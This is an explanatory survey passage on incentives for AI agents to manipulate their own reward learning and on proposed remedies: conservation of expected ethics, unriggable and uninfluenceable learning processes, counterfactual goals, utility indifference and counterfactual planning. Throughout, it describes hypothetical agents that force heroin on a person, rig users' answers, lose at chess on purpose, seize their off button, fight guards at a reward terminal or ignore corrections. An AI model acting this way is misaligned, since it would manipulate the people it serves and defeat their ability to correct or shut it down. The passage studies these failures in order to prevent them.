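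For example, a second reward function could be the one the AI settled on, with 3 subtracted from everything that happens after forced heroin. The person would still seek more heroin after being forced, because the subtraction lowers the value of all their options equally. But forcing heroin would now score −1 instead of 2, while leaving the person alone would still score 1. Both reward functions fit the behaviour perfectly, so the AI's choice depends on which one it gave a higher probability at the start. Armstrong's list of 25 functions included only the first of the two.

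The person's behaviour would be more informative if they could influence an event X that always accompanied the heroin. A rational person who preferred the world with forced heroin would try to bring X about, and one who preferred to be left alone would try to prevent it. Taylor suggests that if the person did neither, the AI should conclude that the two circumstances are about equally good, which would leave the AI no reason to influence X.

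Armstrong accepted that behaviour doesn't reveal these constants and that designers would need a way to put the two circumstances on a common scale. He had treated a desperate search for heroin as a sign that heroin brings a high reward. Taylor asked why it wasn't a sign that being without heroin brings a very low reward, and Armstrong conceded the point.

They also disagreed about whether this AI makes people's preferences easier to satisfy. Taylor noted that addicts might demand twice as much heroin as the AI could supply, so their preferences would be harder to satisfy, yet the AI might still give them heroin. An AI that aimed to make preferences easy to satisfy would make people want something already true, such as a speed of light above 100 metres per second, and nothing in Armstrong's model explains why it would do that. Armstrong answered that giving people heroin was only the first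 step. Once the person was addicted, the AI could offer more heroin in exchange for agreeing that some reward function r was their true one, and so "learn" any r it chose. Taylor predicted that a precise version of this argument would also fail because of the missing constants.

Armstrong later restated his argument in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. He accepts that a CIRL robot with such circumstance-dependent rewards is technically immune to bias, because it only updates its beliefs about a fixed θ. In practice, however, the robot still chooses what the person will end up pursuing, based on which circumstance it expects to score higher. He also accepts that this choice depends on the robot's prior, and suggests that designers could set the prior so that both circumstances have a similar value.

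To do so, they would have to tell the robot which reward functions are compound, meaning that they switch between functions depending on what the robot does. This is hard because which functions look compound depends on which ones the robot starts from. Suppose function C equals A if the robot drugs the person and B if it doesn't, while D does the reverse. C and D look compound when defined this way, but A equals C if the robot drugs the person and D if it doesn't, so a robot that started from C and D would consider A compound. A preference for simpler functions might settle the matter, but Armstrong isn't sure it would, because treating a human as something that maximises the effect of opioids might look simpler than modelling an actual human.

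### Which claims hold up

Armstrong's original claim was too broad. An agent can have a goal that depends on what it learns and still have no reason to manipulate its learning, if it uses one consistent model in which the person's values are fixed before it acts. Christiano and Taylor were right about this, and nobody in the exchange named a working CIRL system that behaved as Armstrong feared. Armstrong was right that a rule such as "the goal is whatever the user says" rewards the agent for forcing an answer. Christiano agreed but doubted that anyone would write such a rule.

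The AI in *Heroin model* isn't manipulating its own learning, since it has learned everything it needs before it acts. It uses one consistent model, which treats the person's preferences as fixed. Christiano's argument therefore doesn't rule out this AI or protect the person. Heroin changes what the person wants, but the AI's human model leaves this out. Taylor's point about constants shows that such an AI wouldn't necessarily force heroin on anyone, but only because its prior might happen to favour leaving people alone.

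The missing information is how the person feels about the AI forcing heroin on them, which they could simply tell it beforehand. Christiano's first remedy has the agent learn this kind of preference. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* considers a similar solution, in which the human's first action signals which circumstance they prefer. Armstrong notes that this requires the human to know that the robot might manipulate them and to have a way to communicate what they want in enough detail.

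## Formal conditions on a learning process

Designers need a test for which rules for learning values reward an agent for forcing an answer. Armstrong spent several years looking for one. He began with conditions on how an agent's credences may change, and later worked with researchers at DeepMind on properties of the learning process.

### Conservation of expected ethics

In the second version of Cake or Death, the agent knew that its programmer would say "cake" but kept its credence in cake at 0.5 until it heard the answer. Armstrong compares this with ordinary belief. A Bayesian who knows what it will believe tomorrow should already believe it today, which philosophers call the reflection principle. He asks the same of values and calls the condition "conservation of expected ethics":

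E(P(C(u)) | a) = P(C(u))

This must hold for every reward function u and every action a, where C(u) again means that u is the correct reward function. The left side is the credence in u that the agent expects to have after taking action a, and the right side is its current credence in u.

The agent can still learn a lot. If it can't predict the programmer's answer, asking moves its credence in cake from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, which average 0.5. If it knows the answer will be "cake", its credence must already be 1, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

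An earlier post, *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, compares any two actions rather than an action with the present. Doing nothing is also an action, so the expected credence should be the same whether or not the agent asks.

Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee this. A reply under the post describes a child who knows their mother would forbid them to take a cookie. By the child's rule, taking it becomes wrong only once she has said so. The child therefore takes the cookie without asking, even though their factual beliefs are all correct.

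The condition rules out this evasion but allows some flagrant manipulation. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, imagines an AI that builds a robot to rewire people to give one of two answers at random. The AI could also build a robot that predicts people's answers and rewires them to say the opposite. If the AI initially considers both answers equally likely, its expected credence in each stays at 0.5 in either case.

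*Uninfluenceable agents* explains that an agent might want random answers because real learning can be slow or incomplete. Suppose the delivery robot has equal credence in "home" and "office", its goal is whatever the user says, and finding the user to ask carries a penalty of 0.1, so asking scores 0.9. If the robot could make the user send it a random message, "home" or "office", without a penalty, it would score 1 because it would then be certain of its goal, but the user would get the item in the right place only half the time.

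### When a fact about values depends on other facts

Armstrong had already found another gap, in statements that combine values with circumstances. Suppose the agent can make three of the easy option or one of the other. Either cake or death is the easy option, and the agent will find out which before it acts. With even credences, it will make three of the easy option and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Now suppose the agent expects a reliable source to tell it that "the moral value is the hard one". Once it learns which option is hard, it will know that option is correct and make one of it, scoring 1. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.5 to avoid hearing the sentence. If it expected to hear that the moral value was the easy one, it would score 3 and have a strong incentive to listen.

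Conservation of expected ethics doesn't prevent this. The example treats cake and death symmetrically, so the agent's credence in each is 0.5 whether or not it hears the sentence. But its credence in cake *given that cake is easy* falls from 0.5 to 0.

The earlier post gives a version in which the easy task always succeeds and the hard one succeeds one time in ten. An agent that picks a task at random has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. After it hears that the hard task is the moral one, it can expect at most 0.1. A commenter objected that this is just bad news, which gives a Bayesian agent no reason to stop anyone from delivering it.

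The objection is right about an agent that doesn't know which sentence it will hear. In the version with three of one thing or one of the other, such an agent would give each sentence a probability of 0.5, so listening would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, more than 1.5. Armstrong's agent has a reason to avoid the source because it knows what the source will say and hasn't let this affect its values.

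His stronger condition requires the same conservation given any fact h:

E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h)

If the agent knows that it would hear "the moral value is the hard one", it must already assign probability 0 to cake being the moral value given that cake is easy. It will make one of the hard option whether or not it listens, so both choices score 1.

The stronger condition also rules out rewiring people. Let h be the fact that the user would have answered "home" to a plain question, and suppose the robot trusts plain answers. Given h, the robot expects to end up with a credence in home of 1 if it asks plainly, 0.5 if it rewires the user at random, and 0 if it reverses the user's answer. The three actions therefore have different effects given h, even though their effects are the same on average.

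But this requirement is too strong if it applies to every fact. Suppose the delivery robot has a good human model and a starting credence of 0.6 in home, and let h be the fact that the user says "home". Given h, the robot's credence in home should be 1 if it asked openly and 0.6 if it forced the user to say it. Read literally, the condition forbids this difference. The earlier post avoids the problem because its condition covers only events that don't depend on the agent's actions.

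Armstrong acknowledges that the stronger condition may be too strict to be useful and that designers may have to restrict the facts it covers. He also doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies it. One idea is to start with rough credences and adjust them until the equalities hold, but extreme values might distort the result. Designers might also want an agent to actively seek out its values, but adding that preference would break the equalities again. The agent might then avoid someone whose contrary view would make it less certain.

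### Unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, moved from the agent's credences to the rule that produces them. Their definitions use four ingredients:

- An environment μ gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the agent's next action.
- A prior ξ gives the agent's initial probability for each environment.
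- A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions.
- A reward-learning process ρ gives P(R|h, ρ), the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h.

The agent chooses the policy with the highest value:

V(π) = Σ P(h|π, ξ) Σ P(R|h, ρ) R(h)

This is Dewey's formula in different notation, and ρ can again be any rule, including "the goal is whatever the user says".

In a causal diagram, arrows run from the policy to the agent's actions and from the environment to the agent's observations. The actions and observations together make up the history. For a general learning process, another arrow runs from the history to the reward function. The policy can then affect the reward function through the history, which creates the risk of manipulation.

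In the safe version of the diagram, the arrow into the reward function comes from the environment instead. The agent still learns about the environment from the history, and the history still determines how much reward the agent gets, but no path leads from the policy to the reward function.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if it fits the safe diagram. Formally, there has to be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment, such that for every reward function and every complete history

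P(R|h, ρ) = Σ P(R|η, μ) P(μ|h, ξ)

where the sum runs over environments. The agent uses its history to work out which environment it is probably in, and η says which reward function goes with that environment. Learning about values is then the same as learning facts that the agent's actions don't affect.

The second property concerns the average learnt reward function after a complete history:

e(h) = Σ P(R|h, ρ) R

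For example, if a history leaves the delivery robot with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, e(h) is 0.6 u(home) + 0.4 u(office). A process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy:

Σ P(h|g, π, ξ) e(h) doesn't depend on π

Here g is the history so far, and the condition must hold for every g. An agent with an unriggable process can learn which reward function is correct, but it can't shift the average in a direction it prefers. This applies the idea behind conservation of expected ethics to whole policies.

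### A child choosing a career

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer decides which. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks.

The learning rule stays the same throughout, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

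| The child's belief | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Score for asking the mother | Score for asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either career | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| The answers are independent, with even odds for each parent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
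| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, there are two possible environments, one for each career. The rule η assigns the banker function to the banker environment and the doctor function to the doctor environment. The child can learn which environment it is in by asking either parent.

If the answers are independent, the child still can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. But it is influenceable, because no rule η can produce it. If the child asks the mother and she says "banker", the child becomes certain of the banker function, whatever the father would have said. The rule must therefore assign that function with certainty to both possible environments, including the one where the father would say "doctor". But if the child had asked the father in that environment, the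 child would have become certain of the doctor function, so η would also have to assign the doctor function to it with certainty, which is a contradiction.

If the child knows that the parents will disagree, it can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. It asks the mother, because she will send it into the easier career. The child learns nothing about its parents by asking, since it already knew both answers.

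*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that the middle case is fragile, because the process is unriggable only if "mother says banker, father says doctor" is exactly as likely as the reverse. Suppose the child reads in the mother's diary that she favours banking. This one piece of true information makes the process riggable, since asking the mother will now certainly lead to "banker", for a score of 10, while asking the father still leads to it half the time, for an average score of 5.5. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would have revealed the father's answer too, and the child would have had no reason to prefer asking either parent.

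*Reward function learning* gives a similar example, in which a robot can ask either an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. The infant answers at random, and the robot adopts the first answer it gets. If the robot has no idea what the adult will say, this process is unriggable. The robot is therefore indifferent between asking the adult and asking the infant, and would ask the infant if the infant were slightly closer.

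### Losing at chess on purpose

In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its reward function gives 1 minus the value of the first one. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play.

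Each reward function has probability one half whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the learning process is unriggable. But after the swap, an agent playing white gets its reward if white fails to win. Losing is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then loses on purpose.

The agent can't change how likely each reward function is, but it can change which one it gets when it plays white. Armstrong's stronger condition, uninfluenceability, would forbid this, because given that the coin lands heads, the probability that the agent wants white to win is 1 without the swap and 0 with it. *Uninfluenceable agents* describes an uninfluenceable process as one that is unriggable given all background information about the universe.

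### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's credence in a reward function is the average of the probabilities that the rule η assigns to it in each environment, weighted by how likely each environment is given the history. By conservation of expected evidence, the expected future probability of each environment equals its present probability, whatever policy the agent follows. Since η doesn't depend on the policy either, the expected credence in each reward function stays the same.

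An unriggable process can still be influenceable, as the child with independent parents shows, but Armstrong and colleagues prove a weaker result. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that predicts the same observations and has the same average reward function after every complete history, though the uninfluenceable process may need a larger set of environments. The value of a policy depends only on these predictions and averages, so both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

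In one such process for the child, the reward function is twice the banker function if both parents would say "banker", twice the doctor function if both would say "doctor", and zero everywhere if they would disagree. When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average of the two possible reward functions is the banker function itself, as in the original process.

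The general proof builds the reward function from the changes that observations make to the average. Because the process is unriggable, the expected change is zero whichever action the agent takes. A deterministic environment fixes what the agent would observe after every possible sequence of actions. The proof assigns to each environment the starting average plus all the changes those observations would cause, including those after actions the agent never takes. Once the agent has acted, the changes from actions it didn't take average to zero, so only the changes from its own observations remain.

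The child's starting average is half the banker function plus half the doctor function. Hearing "banker" adds half the banker function and subtracts half the doctor function. If both parents would say "banker", this change counts twice, giving 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. This result differs from the doubled functions above but works equally well.

Sometimes the extra environments have to be impossible. Suppose the parents write down their answers, and the child chooses which parent to listen to and then sees both answers. When the answers differ, the child knows which of the four environments it is in, but the correct reward function still depends on which parent it chose. No rule based on those four environments can reproduce this dependence. The proof therefore adds 12 environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written,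 and gives each of the 16 the same probability. The effects of the impossible environments balance out, so the child's predictions stay correct.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more natural equivalent of the original example. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. Each answer is as likely as it was with independent parents, but the child now has only one fact to learn, the ghost's opinion. If the child found the ghost's diary, the child would know what either parent would say, so the process would stay unriggable.

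The equivalence doesn't make manipulation less harmful. The chess player's learning process is unriggable, so it has an uninfluenceable equivalent. Both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, so an agent using the equivalent would still make the swap and lose on purpose. To rule this out, designers need a process that is uninfluenceable in environments that describe the world as it is.

### Accepting a sure loss

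An agent with a riggable learning process may choose an action that is worse under every reward function it could learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because that leads to the banker function and a score of 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor function and a score of 1.

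Judged by the banker function alone, asking the mother is worth 9 and asking the father is worth 10. Judged by the doctor function alone, they are worth 0 and 1. By asking the mother, the child therefore gives up 1 point under either function, and it would accept any penalty below 9 to get the easier reward function.

*Reward function learning* describes a robot that can push a lever to decide whether its goal is cooking or washing. The robot first makes two pizzas, then walks to the lever and sets it to cooking so that the pizzas count in full. The walk only serves to justify what the robot has already done. The robot would have scored higher on both reward functions if it had cooked and then stopped.

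An agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another by every reward function the process could settle on. Such a policy also does worse by any weighted average of those functions. The agent could still prefer it if choosing it shifted the average toward functions that give higher numbers, but in an unriggable process the choice of policy can't shift the average.

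Some riggable processes don't lead to a sure loss either. For example, without the penalty, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. But Armstrong and colleagues show that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent accept a sure loss. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, so that a weighted average of two functions becomes the same weighted average of their replacements.

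Suppose the agent can choose between two actions that lead to different expected reward functions. The relabelling makes every function give exactly 1 more for the second action than for the first, but it also makes the rewards much higher in the function that the first action leads to. The agent then takes the first action to get the function with higher rewards, even though the second action has a higher reward under every function. The table shows the relabelling for the child next to the version with the penalty.

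| | Mother, with penalty | Father, with penalty | Mother, relabelled | Father, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the banker function | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| By the doctor function | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| By the function the child will have learnt | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The theorem is about what could happen with other rewards, so an agent with a riggable process won't necessarily behave badly with the rewards it has. But designers can't rely on a riggable process alone to prevent a sure loss. If the process is unriggable, relabelling can't produce a sure loss, because the relabelled process is unriggable too.

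### Where the two approaches stand

Christiano's second approach, indirect normativity, can be uninfluenceable. In the joint distribution that Arbital's article suggests, the user's reward function counts as part of the environment if the robot's actions can't change it, and η returns that reward function. The same is true of the parameter θ in CIRL.

But a fixed goal isn't enough to make a process uninfluenceable. Even the child who picks the mother to get the easier career maximises a fixed function of the complete history. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from this function alone whether the process behind it is riggable. Indirect normativity therefore needs a definition that refers to something the robot can't change. The rule that counts the user's forced answer as the goal is riggable because the robot can change that answer.

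An uninfluenceable learning process can still be bad. *Reward function learning* gives two examples, a process that never learns anything and one that finds out what the adult wants and does the opposite. A process that asks only the infant is also uninfluenceable. The AI in *Heroin model* treats the person's preferences as fixed facts and may still force heroin on them.

The first approach, preferences about process, is harder to classify. *Reward function learning* describes most versions of the approval-directed agent as influenceable and riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback people give. This is true if the learning process includes every rating Hugh will ever enter, since the agent could raise later ratings by flattering him.

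However, Christiano's agent Arthur considers only the rating of its next action. If Hugh gives that rating before Arthur acts, Arthur only learns a fact about Hugh at that step, but if Hugh gives it afterwards, the process is riggable even within a single step. The first approach therefore relies on a short planning horizon and the timing of the ratings, while the second needs a learning process that is safe even for an agent that plans its whole future.

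Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to define many things rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as "a parent". That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants users to be able to correct the agent's rules as they go. *Reward function learning* suggests that a little rigging might be acceptable if the process has other good qualities, and Armstrong and colleagues propose looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

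## Removing the incentive by counterfactuals or indifference

If people can change an agent's learning rule while the agent is running, it can usually steer what it learns. Designers who want to keep the ability to make such changes can leave the rule as it is and change how the agent plans or scores outcomes, so that steering no longer benefits the agent. One option is to give the agent the goal it would have learnt if it had behaved in some fixed way. Another is to give it extra reward to make up for whatever it loses when its goal changes. Designers can also have the agent plan with a model in which its actions don't affect what people teach it.

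### What the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual method with an envelope. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function they wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. If the agent obeys properly, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because nothing it does can change what the person wrote. If the instruction instead refers to whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope.

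A third instruction refers to what the person would have put in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a note of its own, but it gains nothing by doing so because it can't learn from that note what the person would have written.

The same method works for any learning process ρ. Designers choose a default policy π and work out what the agent would have learnt by following it in each environment μ:

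P(R|η_π, μ) = Σ P(h|π, μ) P(R|h, ρ)

The sum runs over complete histories h. The first factor is the probability of a history if the agent follows the default policy, and the second is the probability that the original process would then arrive at the reward function R. The new rule η_π depends only on the environment, as it must for the process to be uninfluenceable. The agent doesn't have to follow the default policy, because it can learn about the environment from its actual actions and observations.

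The delivery robot whose goal is whatever the user says, and which loses 0.3 if it has to go to the office, would give up as much as 0.12 to force the answer "home". If the default policy is to ask openly, the robot's goal becomes what the user would have said to an open question. A forced answer is no evidence about that, so forcing the user scores 0.6 and asking openly scores 0.88, the same scores as for a robot whose goal is what the user wanted beforehand.

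Everitt and colleagues point out that, in the counterfactual version, designers don't have to specify how a person's words depend on what the person wants. The agent only has to predict what the person would have said.

### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on their example of a child who asks a parent which career to choose. The agent moves on a 4 × 3 grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point, the mother two squares east, money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 for every turn. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

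The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks. Until it asks, it gives each reward function a weight of one half. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east to the mother, so its goal is whichever career she would name. The researchers trained both agents by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each setup. The table shows the scores of the best policies the agents learnt.

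| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Standard agent, by its own score | Standard agent, true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Their answers are independent, with even odds for each | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
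| They agree, with even odds on either career | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setup, the standard agent asks the mother a question whose answer it can already predict, because the banker reward function counts in full only once she has answered. It spends five turns walking to her and back to the money, while the counterfactual agent takes the money in one turn.

In the second case, the standard agent doesn't ask either parent, because both would tell it to become a doctor, which is worth little. As long as it doesn't ask, the money counts at half its value, so going straight to the money scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor reward function, which is the correct one, that trip only wastes a turn. The counterfactual agent already knows what the mother would say and collects the stethoscope.

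The standard agent asks the father in the third setup because he is closer. It reaches its goal in three turns and scores 9.7 if he says "banker" or 0.7 if he says "doctor", an average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then collects the wrong object and scores −0.3. Its true average is therefore 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

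When the parents always agree, the father's answer reveals what the mother would say. The counterfactual agent therefore asks him too, even though its default policy is to walk to her.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the true scores by taking the counterfactual process as correct, which makes the mother right by definition. If the father were right, the third result would be reversed. The standard agent's true score would be 5.2, and the counterfactual agent's would be 0.5 × 5.0 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 2.25.

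The first two failures don't depend on whose answer is correct. Walking to the mother to hear a known answer wastes four turns under both reward functions, and in the second setup both parents say "doctor", so these two results are the stronger evidence for the method. The experiments don't test whether an agent could work out what someone would have said, because the setup gives the agent that information.

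### Choosing the default policy

The default policy doesn't have to be a good way to do the job. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks. Half of the attendees are adults, and two thirds look as mature as they are. The robot loses 1 if it asks for ID. A human checks one person in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if that person's wristband is wrong. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

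This robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. Giving one to a person who looks underage has an expected score of about 0.99, because a human rarely checks, while withholding it scores 0.

Armstrong and O'Rourke fix this with a default policy of always asking for ID. The robot now gains 1 for serving people who would have had a wristband under that policy, and those people are exactly the adults. Handing out extra wristbands no longer helps, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The default policy would score −1 per person on average, but the robot never has to carry it out.

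The delivery robot can't rig its own learning process, but its designers can do so by accident if they choose a bad default policy. If the default policy were to force the user to say "home", the robot would go home whatever the user wanted.

A related method shows how odd the results can be. Armstrong and colleagues also make a process unriggable by algebra, which stops the agent from shifting the average reward function it will learn. After each action, they add a correction to whatever the agent learns:

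correction = average expected under the default policy − average expected after the action

Suppose the default policy is to ask openly, so the expected average is 0.6 u(home) + 0.4 u(office). A robot that forces the answer "home" would learn u(home), and the correction turns this back into that average. A Bayesian robot with a good human model would conclude the same.

If the default policy is to force the answer "home", the expected average is u(home). A robot that asks openly and hears "office" then maximises 0.4 u(home) + 0.6 u(office). Going home is worth 0.4, and going to the office is worth 0.3 after the 0.3 penalty for the trip, so the robot goes home even though the user honestly asked for the office. In an example with the same structure, Armstrong and colleagues find that an agent can maximise 1.5 times one reward function minus half of another, a combination that corresponds to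 neither answer.

#### Working out the counterfactual

The counterfactual is easy to define for the wristband robot, because checking someone's ID reveals their age. It is harder to predict what a person would have said in a conversation that never happened. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to estimate this if the causes of the person's feedback are stable and work the same way in the actual and counterfactual cases.

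They use the grid where an agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the user corrects it to favour diamonds. The default policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has already explored the grid and learnt how the user makes corrections can predict this correction, so it collects diamonds without visiting the user.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities of its world. They say that when its estimate is wrong, designers should define the counterfactual using that estimate. The agent then still has no reason to steer its learning, but it may pursue an answer that the person would never have given. Everitt and colleagues add that the calculation can take a lot of computation. They also note that the agent may still want more information about the counterfactual, which could lead it to interrogate the user.

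#### Corrections the default policy would not have prompted

Suppose the delivery robot parks in front of a fire door and the user tells it not to. If the robot's default policy was to ask one question about the address and then wait, the robot would not have blocked the door under that policy, and the user would not have corrected it. Everitt and colleagues warn that a counterfactual agent may ignore such a correction. This is a serious limitation because people often correct a robot for something it has just done.

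Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method doesn't suit people who want actual control over the agent. They offer a variant in which the reward depends on events the agent can't influence or tell apart from the real ones. In the concert example, serving a drink affects the reward only if the human checker happened to pick that person. The robot gains 1 if the person had valid ID and loses 1 if not. It can't affect whom the checker picks, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. More generally, once the event people use to control the agent has happened and the agent can't undo it, the agent follows the reward function for that event.

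### Compensating the agent for a new goal

In the second half of his 2015 paper, Armstrong lets the agent's goal change but removes any gain or loss from the change. The idea came from work on off buttons. An AI that knows about its off button has a reason to take control of the button before doing anything suspicious. Designers could make the AI believe that nobody will ever press it, but that belief is hard to define, and false beliefs could have unpredictable effects in a very capable system.

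Armstrong changes the AI's values instead. He imagines sending the shutdown signal through a random device that very occasionally blocks it. Designers give each world in which the signal gets through the same utility as the matching world in which the device blocks it. The AI expects the same utility either way, so it has no reason to protect itself from the signal.

The same method works for a signal that replaces one reward function, u, with another, v. Write u→v for the event that the signal gets through, and u→u for the very unlikely event that the device blocks it permanently. After the change, the agent maximises

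v − E(v|u→v) + E(u|u→u)

plus a constant left over from any earlier changes. The second term removes what the agent expects to earn from its new reward function. The third gives it what it would have expected to earn if it had kept the old one. Both are fixed once the change has happened, so from then on the agent simply maximises v.

Suppose the delivery robot currently maximises u(home), and one route home passes the restaurant, where there is a 0.4 chance that the user will send it to the office. The simple algorithm would accept a detour that lowered its utility by up to 0.4 to avoid the restaurant. With compensation, a robot that the user sends to the office scores 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, the same as if it had gone home. Both routes are worth 1 before subtracting any loss from the detour, so the robot won't take the detour.

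Compensation also removes the gain from forcing the answer "home". If the office trip carries a penalty of 0.3, a robot sent to the office scores 0.7 − 0.7 + 1, which is again 1.

The main limitation is that the agent doesn't try to learn. If a detour to the restaurant carries a penalty of 0.1, the robot values the trip at 0.9 and going straight home at 1. It therefore goes home without asking, and the item arrives at the right place only six times in ten. The robot is also indifferent to forcing an answer, as long as doing so carries no penalty.

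Designers could add a reward for learning, but this could make the robot seek information even when doing so loses more than the information is worth. A bonus of 0.15 for hearing from the user would send the robot to the restaurant even if it were 95% sure of home, when the answer is worth only 0.05 to the user and the trip loses 0.1. Armstrong argues that designers could at least estimate the effect of such a bonus precisely.

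An indifferent agent also doesn't prepare for its next goal. Suppose the robot could get home slightly faster, for a gain of 0.01, by throwing away its pass to the office building. If the user then sends it to the office, it can't get in, so it earns 0, as it expected. Its score is 0 − 0 + 1.01 = 1.01. It would score only 1 by keeping the pass, so it throws the pass away. Armstrong notes that the agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. Indifference requires this, though he accepts that it may be undesirable.

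He also mentions that the agent may not look after the equipment that updates its values, and may build other agents without it. *Human Control* (2023) describes an improved version, causal indifference, which addresses some of these problems. The agent evaluates its plans as if someone had set the instruction from outside, whatever the agent did, so it still has no reason to influence the instruction but does prepare for each possible one. If the delivery robot gave "office" a weight of 0.4, it would value the pass at 0.4 and would no longer throw it away to gain 0.01. Causal indifference also discourages the agent from building others that resist correction, but it doesn't encourage the agent to keep people properly informed.

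An indifferent agent often faces several equally good actions, so its behavior depends on how it breaks ties. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) defines an agent that breaks ties by choosing an action that leaves its reward function unchanged, if one is available. The paper proves that this agent is corrigible, meaning roughly that it doesn't resist correction, in a broad range of model worlds that meet certain constraints.

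### Planning without the agent's own influence

Changing what an agent values can have the same effect as changing what it believes. Suppose an agent's reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads. It will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet can't lower its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent certain of tails would do the same. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Armstrong's result that ignorance and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense. Designers can therefore change the model the agent plans with instead of its reward.

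*Value learners & wireheading* suggests removing the incentive to manipulate in the case of an AI that has to flag every handwritten 9 in a set of images. A neural network scores each decision between −1 and 1, and people's corrections train the network further. If the AI plans for the scores it will get after those corrections, it may gain by influencing the people who make them.

The post proposes that the AI plan with a model that predicts the corrections but leaves out how its own actions could influence them. The model doesn't have to be accurate. Unlike an indifferent agent, the AI would still have a reason to learn. It would want to practise on images that don't count towards its score, because the corrections improve the scoring network. The post's author finds it odd for an agent to plan as though its actions lacked effects it would otherwise expect, but thinks that people reason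 about moral information in a somewhat similar way.

The delivery robot shows a weakness of this remedy. Suppose it plans as if the user will say "home" with probability 0.6, however it gets the answer. Asking openly and forcing the answer then both score 0.88, so the robot no longer expects to gain 0.12 by force. But it ignores that a forced answer is worthless, so it would use force if that were even slightly quicker. The robot with the counterfactual goal, by contrast, expects to lose 0.28 by forcing the answer.

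#### An agent with an input terminal

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, applies the idea to an agent whose users can enter a new reward function at a terminal while it runs. He describes the agent with two models, a learning world that represents the agent's actual situation and a planning world. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and takes the same action in the learning world.

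In Holtman's example, the agent's reward function counts paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the terminal to enter a new reward function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at every step. If its planning world is realistic, it enters the new function. It would fight the people guarding the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning.

Holtman then redraws the planning world so that the present reward function scores all later steps, whatever anyone enters at the terminal. The agent then gains nothing by entering the huge function, so it makes paperclips. The real terminal still works, and when people enter a new reward function, the agent adopts it at the next step. Holtman says this agent behaves exactly like one he defined earlier with a compensating term, but that the diagrams make it much easier to see why it is safe.

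The agent is indifferent only to the signal from the terminal, so it could still take the terminal apart for spare parts or scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the paperclip factory and giving the agent a supply of both near the factory that is easier to get.

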